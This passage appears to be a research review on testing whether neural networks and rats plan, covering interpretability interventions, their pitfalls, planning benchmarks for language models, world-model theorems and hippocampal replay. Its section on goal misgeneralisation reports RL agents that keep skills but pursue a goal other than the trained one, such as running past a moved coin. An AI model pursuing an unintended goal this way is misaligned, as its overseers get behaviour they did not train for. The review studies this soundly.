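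Suppose the copied part holds only "left" or "right", and the agent has two fixed reflexes. At the start square, it turns to the named side. Anywhere else, it heads for the top of the corridor it is in. These reflexes never failed in training, because every run began at the start square and the agent reached any food at a bend on its way up. The table shows where this agent's whole route matches the planner's.

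| New target | Start square | First square, left | Below top, left | First square, right | Below top, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Match | Match | Match | No | No |
| Left bend | No | No | No | No | No |
| Top right | Match | No | No | Match | Match |
| Right bend | No | No | No | No | No |

The accuracy is 6 out of 20, or 30%. But the most obvious experiment, which moves the target from one top to the other and begins at the start square, succeeds in both directions.

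A third reflex, "if you are in the other corridor, go back to the start", would raise the score to 10 out of 20. The agent would then reach both tops from anywhere but still run past both bends. If the researcher compared only the next move, this agent would match the planner in 18 of the 20 cases. It would fail only when it started just above the target bend, where it would go up instead of down. A high score can therefore come from a measure that barely distinguishes a planner from a set of reflexes.

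Even 20 matches would not show that the agent works out its route, because the enlarged maze table would match in every case too.

Few experiments on trained networks fill in such a grid. The injections of "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems covered many starting points but only two targets, and the Sokoban levels with a short and a long route offered only one alternative. Hanna and Ameisen came closer by swapping planned nouns between ten Chinese sentences in every combination.

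### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Researchers rarely know in advance which part of a network holds a variable, and the variable may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that swapping values along it produces the outputs the causal model predicts. Because this training rewards only the right output, it can find a direction that produces that output even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent the variable.

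Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit holds the number and affects the output. The first also holds it but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose x is 1 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. A researcher could instead swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Their sum is 1 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run, so the edit adds 2 to each of them. The three units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces the right answer through the second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run, while the third unit, which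 normally carries the number, still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. After an opening clause that names Mary and John, the model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The team looked for a direction that represents which name came first, both in the units of one layer and in the running state to which every layer adds its output. Earlier work had found that the units of that layer matter little for this task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100% mean the average preference reversed.

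| What the team swapped | Units of one layer | Running state |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the part that has no direct effect downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The three swaps had similar effects in the running state, but in the single layer, the learned direction had a large effect while copying the whole layer had almost none. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

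In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They show that a correct direction can also fail one of the tests. In the three-unit network, removing the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

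Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 direction was never a success, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running state. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so a partial shift from one of them matters. Wu and colleagues reply that, under this measure, moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any behaviour.

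A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. They call for fitting on many examples and testing on separate ones.

The reply weakens the test that removes part of a direction, but it does not explain why the learned direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address this comparison by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the output in the opposite direction. On CausalGym, a set of grammar tests, the median score of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of copying the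 whole state.

Most of this excess comes from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. The usual objective also produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A learned direction that redirects a maze agent may therefore lead us to overestimate how much the network relies on a target at that place, or to infer a target where there is none.

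### Networks that compensate for ablation

An edit can also have little effect on behaviour even when the edited component matters. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model as it recalled a fact, another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. If the removed layer had carried a planned target, such compensation could have kept the change in behaviour small and made the target look unimportant.

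Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several model families when they ablated individual attention heads. It was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. One cause was that models rescale their activations before producing an output, so removing a component changes the scale of everything else.

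*Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* argues that the compensating components are at work all along, not only in response to damage, as the word "repair" suggests. On this account, a later component counteracts an earlier one. When researchers remove the earlier component, the later one counteracts less, which looks like a repair. Setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value from another run is then like giving different doses of the same treatment, so researchers can learn more by varying the dose than by relying on a single one.

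Compensation after an ablation can also reveal backup components. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* removes the main group of components first, then measures which previously unimportant ones become important. In a maze agent that stores two copies of its target, ablating either copy alone might have no effect, but ablating the second after the first would stop the agent from finding the food.

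### Activations outside their normal range

An edited network may be in a state that no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a pair of activations always falls within a circle of radius 1, and that one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is normal on its own.

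Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods, including steering by a difference of averages, produced states outside the normal range. They also built a small network in which this kind of steering produced the intended answer only by activating a unit that was inactive for every normal input. When they moved the edited state back into the normal range, the answer no longer changed. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gave the intended answer in one context and an unrelated one in another.

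An edit that produces an unusual state can still show correctly which information affects the output, provided later layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unusual state is a problem depends on what researchers want to conclude. For example, if editing a maze agent's state sends it to the left-hand bend, the state can control the agent's destination. But if the edited state is unusual, the result is much weaker evidence that the agent normally chooses its destination that way.

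Grant and colleagues point out that some of the edits by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by as much as 15. In their own experiments, they used distributed alignment search with an added penalty for moving the edited state away from natural states with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In small artificial networks, it also helped the learned directions work on groups of examples they had not been trained on. But an edit that stays closer to natural states may still use unusual pathways.

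### Mappings that can match any algorithm

So far, a variable has matched a group of units or a direction. Networks may store information in more complicated forms, so researchers could allow a more flexible mapping between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the mapping, almost any network matches any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that:

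- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- some state in each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and return a state that produces that output. In the maze, such a mapping could contain a list of all 20 routes. The agent would then appear to plan even though the routes came from the researcher's mapping.

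The team also found mappings like this in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. They used an algorithm that tracks the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, so a perfect score alone did not show that the model had learned anything.

These mappings had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, not that researchers can learn one from limited data that also works on new cases. Simpler mappings, which only rotate the activations, followed the model's real ability more closely as the model trained. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the simpler mappings for this reason but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

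*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* gives a philosophical answer to this problem. It treats whether a system carries out a computation as relative to a set of permitted mappings, and argues that the choice of mappings should depend on what the explanation is for. It also discusses three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry the information, the system must use it, and the state must be able to be wrong. The last condition suggests a check for planning. If a maze agent's state sometimes wrongly indicates the left-hand bend when the food is at the top, the agent should go to the bend on those runs without any edit.

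Simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model has a unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing, and a separate direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are", even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Using only linear mappings, the team found such false variables in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Researchers could misread a maze network in the same way if one direction recorded the food's location but affected nothing, and another controlled the agent's turns.

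### Controls for an edit

The simplest control is a random direction of the same size, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer? (2026)* adds two stricter controls: directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Across 109 settings, steering shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts close to zero.

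A random direction can also change a model's behaviour. In the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, one made social events rarer by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. Researchers therefore need several random directions, and *What Does Activation Steering Control? (2026)* uses five of matching size. Shuffled labels are also an imperfect control because a direction built from the same examples with random signs can still point partly towards the target, a problem that *SteerCheck (2026)* examines. For a planned target, the most informative comparison is with other targets. An edit for the left-hand bend should stop the agent there, and an equally large edit for the top left should not.

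Researchers should also repeat the edit at other times and places where they expect it to fail, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green" and Ma and Rui did with their rhyme patches. If the edit uses a learned direction, they should also copy the whole state at each of these places, because the direction may work even where the network itself carries no relevant information.

Activations copied from a real donor run avoid the exaggerated strengths that steering often uses. The best donor run differs from the recipient run only in the target, since copying a whole state also copies every other difference. In the maze, both runs should start from the same square, with only the food in a different place. Even then, the copied state may combine with the rest of the recipient's state in a way that never occurs naturally, so researchers should measure how far activations in later layers depart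 from their normal range.

Researchers should limit the mapping before they see the results and try it on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well, the score probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned. They should also fit the mapping on some cases and count matches on others. In the maze, they could fit it with three of the targets and test it on the fourth.

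Geiger and colleagues' method starts with a hypothesis, but the search for a part of the network that matches it may try many places, and some will match by chance. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the planner's 20 routes before the test, along with the routes each rival would take. The planner and the agent with three reflexes take different routes in exactly ten cases, those where the target is a bend. A network that matches the planner in all ten cannot be using those reflexes, regardless of how it scores on the other ten.

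## Giving a network goals it was not trained on

The enlarged maze table matches a planner on every goal from its training but has no entry for a new one. A planner needs only the new target, because it can use the same map and the same method of finding routes. New goals are therefore a harder test than devaluation in animals, which changes only the value of a familiar outcome.

Experimenters can set a new goal in three ways:

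- change the environment or the instruction, for example by moving the food;
- relabel a familiar problem, so that its structure stays the same but the learned names no longer help;
- write the goal directly into the network's activations.

### Agents that keep pursuing the old goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck.

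Other agents failed in similar ways. One had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of mazes, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and it later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

These failures alone reveal little about whether the agent plans, because an agent that plans a route to the wrong place and one that has merely learned to keep moving right would both run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. If the wall were its destination, the agent should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A learned tendency to move right therefore explains its behaviour better than a plan to reach the wall.

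An agent may also collect a moved coin by accident, because the coin is often on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A success rate on a new goal therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an agent that ignores the goal.

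### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained. Its training mazes had cheese only in the top-right five-by-five region. Mini and colleagues tested the network on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the route to it split from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

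The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the point where the routes split. The cheese's straight-line distance from that point predicted the network's choice even after the team accounted for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route would use only the number of steps, so this suggests a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

About halfway through the network, the team found that 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked the network's preferred move where the routes split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

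The team then gave the network new goals by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Many of these places had never held cheese in training, so this is a better test of novel goals than injecting the common word "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited network was to take the direct route to each square:

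score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and each p is the probability of the right move at that step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

These scores can make the control look more precise than it is. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means the network has only a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly. The network may still reach the goal after a detour, so the score does not measure how often it succeeds.

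The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. When the team copied activations from runs with cheese in the bottom right, the network usually still went to the top right. But at every distance, the single-square edits made the network more likely to reach the target square than it was without them. The network can apparently represent a goal in an unfamiliar place, but a learned tendency to go to the corner competes with that goal.

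The network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a cheese detector learned in one corner will also work in unfamiliar places. This does not explain how the network turns a location into a route. It might work out the route, or it might follow a rule such as "take the turning that leads roughly towards the cheese". Mazes in which the correct first turning leads away from the target would help to separate these explanations.

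### Adding a passage to a network's map

A planner should also find a new route when its map changes. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* by editing a network's map instead of its goal. They trained two transformers to solve mazes from text that listed the open connections between squares, then the start and the target. The networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes.

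The team found features after the first layer that each represent a connection between two particular squares. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a network take a route through it as if it existed. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them.

One of the networks could not solve mazes whose descriptions contained more connections than it had seen in training. When Spies and colleagues instead added an extra connection by changing the network's activations, it behaved correctly in 35% of cases. Part of its difficulty was therefore in processing the longer description, not in using the larger map.

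The edits are good evidence that later layers use the map to choose a route, but they do not show how those layers find it. The edits came so early in the network that they resemble a change to the written description, just as an early patch to a rhyme prompt resembles a change of word.

### Familiar problems under unfamiliar names

To test language models, researchers often disguise a known planning problem. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order, one block at a time. Researchers can replace words such as "stack" and "clear" with random strings without changing the rules or the solutions. A conventional planning program does just as well on the disguised version, but learned associations with the original words no longer help.

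In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models 45 new tasks in each of eight kinds of problem. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked their answers. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program.

| Solver | All 360 tasks | All 360, disguised | 45 Blocksworld tasks | 45 Blocksworld, disguised |
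|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 rarely succeeded, and only when the names were familiar. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without familiar names, although it wrote much longer reasoning.

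Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the disguised problems, but this cannot explain most of its success. Its written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four kinds of problem from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. Disguising the problems reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 in the recognised kinds and 141 in the others.

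Success on these tasks is still weak evidence of planning inside the network. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any arrangement and does not require comparing alternatives. The models could also write down possible steps and read them back, so the plan may have been in the text rather than in the activations.

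Failure on a disguised task is ambiguous too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's terms while keeping the solutions the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every name changed. The model always attempted an answer, and the additional failures came from actions that were badly formed or that the rules did not allow at that point. Many of these failures may be reading errors. But a model that loses track of the blocks will also propose illegal moves, so the experiment does not fully separate misreading from bad planning.

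### A language model's map and plan in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both changed goals and probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on seven-by-seven grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

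The team then added a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. The model succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To recover the model's map, the team trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. Their top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. They recovered walls much less reliably, so the recovered map is of little use for finding a route around them.

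Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the recovered map. On average, 82.5% were, compared with 86.9% on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map. The team takes this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate map. But in open space, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would fit the recovered map by chance.

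Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. They identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Their best result for five correct moves in a row was 7.3%, from activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get five in a row only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes to a goal often continue in the same direction for several steps. A predictor that had learned common routes would be a fairer comparison.

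The interventions mostly failed. The team patched in activations from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the positions where the grid is drawn or just before the model's answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The study shows that the model's activations contain a rough map and some information about later moves, but not that the model uses either to choose its moves.

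### Why a wide range of goals requires a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment that others can recover. The proof assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
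- the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
- the agent always makes the same choice given the same goal and history;
- for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The steps in these goals are subgoals, each of which may take many actions, and a goal can also offer a choice between two sequences. Under these assumptions, an experimenter can estimate the probability P that an action has a particular result just by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. The error is at most

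√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Agents that can reach longer goals therefore reveal a more accurate model.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on some unknown share of attempts. The experimenter lets the agent choose between making the door open at most three times in ten attempts and making it open more than three times. A competent agent usually picks the likelier option. The experimenter then repeats the choice with four, five and so on in place of three, and the number at which the agent switches shows roughly how often the door opens.

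Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them. They also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not have learned such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

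The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent consults the model when it chooses an action. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Suppose a planner filled in a maze table with a column for every possible sequence of subgoals. An agent using that table would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover the whole map from its choices, but the agent would only look up one entry per move.

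Such a table would be enormous, so a network of limited size would probably have to compute many of its answers from shared parts. This makes planning more plausible for very general agents, but the argument is separate from the theorem. Researchers would still need to edit the model inside the network and check that the network's choices change to match.

### Measuring distance from training

Success at a new goal is weak evidence of planning if the network could have generalised from similar goals. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents became much better at pursuing moved coins when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could collect them anywhere in the level. The new positions were far from the old ones on the screen, but a simple rule such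 as "move towards the coin" would work for both, so physical distance can make a goal seem newer than it is.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) offer a measure that depends on what a network has learned. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects, some with new colours or shapes. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing.

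Brown and Young could predict much of the pattern in agents' consistent preferences among new goals with a simple model inspired by theories of associative learning, so this consistency may not be a sign of planning. The model gives weights to features such as "red" and "cross", strengthens them during simulated training, and adds them up for each new object. It predicts which object an agent will pursue, but not how the agent reaches it.

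The same model gives a measure of similarity between a trained goal and a new one. In its simplest form, with one trained goal and all weights starting at zero, the new object's value as a share of the trained object's is

similarity = (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

Here φ lists the features of the trained object, φ′ lists those of the new one, and S describes how strongly each feature affects learning. Suppose shape counts four times as much as colour in SSᵀ, and training used a red cross. A black cross and a red ring each differ from the red cross in one feature, but the black cross has a similarity of 0.8 (4/5) and the red ring has only 0.2 (1/5).

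Researchers need to fit this measure to each kind of network, because shape usually mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's agents, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred the yellow gem. To avoid circular reasoning, they should also fit it on different choices from those used to test for planning.

Researchers could then compare new goals that need equally difficult routes but lie at different distances from the trained goals. If success falls steadily with distance, the network may be generalising from trained goals, or it may be planning but representing unfamiliar goals poorly. Researchers can check for the second possibility by writing the goal into the activations. If the network then reaches goals it missed with the ordinary input, those failures came at least partly from representing the goal rather than finding a route.

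## Recordings of future paths and goals in animal brains

Rats can walk to a goal from new starting points, and before a rat sets off, neuroscientists can often decode a path to the goal from the firing of its brain cells. Most of these recordings come from the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for remembering places and events. As with probes of language models, decoding a path does not show that the rat uses it to choose where to go.

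### How researchers decode a path

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. As a rat walks along a corridor, the cells with fields there fire one after another. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes how place cells also fire in sequences that retrace past paths while the animal rests or pauses during a task, which is called replay.

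To decode a path, researchers first record how often each cell fires at each location while the rat moves around. They then take a short window of τ seconds and work out which location best explains the spikes (single firings) in it:

P(x) = C × Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the cells represent location x, fᵢ(x) is cell i's usual firing rate there, nᵢ is its number of spikes in the window, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula treats the cells as firing independently of one another.

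Suppose one cell fires ten times a second at the right-hand bend of the maze and once a second at the top, while another cell does the reverse. Their combined rate is the same at both places, so the last factor makes no difference. If the first cell fires once in a 20-millisecond window and the second is silent, the bend is ten times as likely as the top (91% against 9%). If only the second cell fires in the next window, also once, the odds reverse. The decoded position then moves from the bend to the top within 40 milliseconds, much faster than a rat can run.

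These fast sequences occur both when a rat moves and when it stops. During movement, the hippocampus has a theta rhythm of about eight cycles a second. Within one cycle, cells can fire in order, from those for places behind the rat to those for places ahead of it, a pattern called a theta sequence. When the rat stops, the hippocampus produces brief bursts of much faster electrical activity called sharp-wave ripples, and most replay occurs during them.

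### Sweeps ahead of the rat

Some firing by place cells looks like noise because it doesn't match where the rat is. In his doctoral thesis, Johnson (2008) showed that much of this firing coherently represented another location, usually when the rat was at a feeder or choice point. At choice points, the represented position moved ahead of the rat to places it might go next. These sweeps accompanied a behaviour called vicarious trial and error, in which a rat pauses and looks back and forth between its options.

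A planner that checked each corridor before choosing would produce such sweeps. A rat might also produce them merely by looking down a corridor and activating the cells it associates with the view, although the sweeps depended on the task and the rat's experience as well.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that as rats approached a fork, their place cells alternated regularly between representing the two upcoming paths, switching about eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger near the decision point but did not appear to directly control which path the rat took. Representing alternatives is part of planning as Bush and colleagues define it, but these cells represented both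 paths in turn regardless of which was better, so any evaluation probably took place elsewhere.

Looking ahead does not guarantee a correct choice. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats had to remember where they had just found a reward. Their theta sequences represented more of the path ahead as the trials went on, and the increase was about the same on correct and error trials. A planner would look ahead just as much if it had the wrong goal.

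### Replay towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at a time while four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well, which changed only from day to day, and another well that the rat could find only by searching. The search wells never repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home had a new combination of start and goal.

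While the rats paused, the team decoded 2,028 sequences that traced paths across the arena, lasting about a tenth of a second on average. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than at any other well. Time spent at the home well could not explain this, because places where the rats had spent longer showed no such effect. The sequences rarely included the last search well, where the rat had recently drunk chocolate but which was never the next goal.

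Pfeiffer and Foster compared the direction of each sequence with the path the rat took next and the path it had just taken. Sequences that began away from home matched the next path much more closely than the previous one, including on the first 19 trials. They still matched the next path when the rat went somewhere other than home, and they represented the home well less than when the rat was going there. A fixed attraction to a well-rewarded place would not change with the rat's next move.

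However, the arena had no obstacles, so the rat needed little more than the direction of home. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that rats can take new routes to an unchanging goal when the hippocampus isn't working. Reaching the goal from a new starting point therefore does not by itself show that rats need these sequences.

In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) used a smaller arena and added barriers. Before each session, they put barriers in six of twelve possible slots, which allows 924 layouts, and chose a new home well. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods, so the rats could see and smell what was behind them. Some rats had more than 90 sessions.

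The team gave each step of a replayed path a high score if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and a low score if it ran across one. They then scored the same paths against the 923 layouts that were not in use. In 27 of 31 sessions, the real layout scored higher than at least 95% of the others. Replay adapted early in each session and did not depend on which way the rat was facing. Rats were also more likely to visit the home well after a replay that ended there.

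Meanwhile, most place fields stayed where they were. Between neighbouring sessions, the firing pattern across all cells was stable at 87% of the locations compared. The rats therefore seem to have kept the same map of places but changed which places it connected, much as a planner would after someone put a wall in the maze.

But replay can avoid walls without being used to choose a route. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, simulated replay adapted to new barriers only because the model's measure of how close places were accounted for them. Widloski and Foster's rats could have learned which places were connected by walking around the new layout. Some of the rats' replays crossed barriers, and the team's simulations suggest that learned connections left over from earlier layouts could explain this.

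A simple property of replay may also account for part of the match with future paths. In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that in the period after a rat stops, replay avoids the path it has just taken. A sequence that avoids the way back is more likely to point where the rat goes next. This avoidance could explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences at the home well tended to point away from the rat's previous path. They had suggested that this might be because going back was never correct. The avoidance does not explain why sequences that started elsewhere ended at the home well.

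### Replay that does not match the next choice

Another group designed a task to separate memories of past rewards from plans for the next choice. Four rats chose among eight arms of a maze, only one of which, the goal, gave a large reward. After a rat collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved without warning to an arm that had not yet been the goal that day. Before every choice, the rat had to wait at a port in the centre, which gave it time to plan.

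While the rats were searching for a new goal, about 20% of the replay of distant places before a choice represented the previous goal, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. These figures exclude trials when the rats had just visited the previous goal or were about to go there. The arm they were about to choose appeared slightly more often than chance in only two of the four rats, and the arm they had just visited appeared less often than chance. The previous goal still dominated replay after the rats had found the new goal and were reliably returning to it.

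Replay did not predict errors either. If the rats used replay to choose an arm, they should have replayed the current goal less often before going to a wrong arm. None of the four rats did, and one replayed it more often. The rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials of a change, but kept replaying it during the next two goals.

The group concluded that replay maintains memories of places that have been rewarding or that the rat has not visited recently. This would explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the home well, where they had often been rewarded. It also fits the eight-arm data, in which replay of the current goal clearly increased only after about five rewards. But reward history alone cannot explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's rats represented home less when they were about to go elsewhere. The tasks also differed, because a rat that knows the eight-arm maze well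 only has to remember which arm to enter, while a rat in the open arena has to find its way from a new place.

Replay can even favour the option the animal does not want. In a T-shaped maze with food on the left and water on the right, experimenters made rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others. This changes the value of an outcome, as spoiling a rat's food does. The rats went more often to the side with what they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the other side. The shift appeared in the rest period before the task after 13 of 15 changes, so that day's runs could not have caused it.

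Other rats replayed the path to a place they had learned to fear, then avoided that place. An animal that plans should represent bad options before rejecting them, so a mismatch between replay and choice does not rule out planning. But if replaying a path counts as evidence of planning whether the rat takes the path or avoids it, that evidence is weak. A theory of replay should predict which path will be replayed and when.

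### Gain and need

One influential theory, from 2018, does this by treating each step of replay as a small calculation that updates the value of an action:

value of action = r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the place the action leads to, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best step to replay next is the one with the highest priority:

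priority = gain × need

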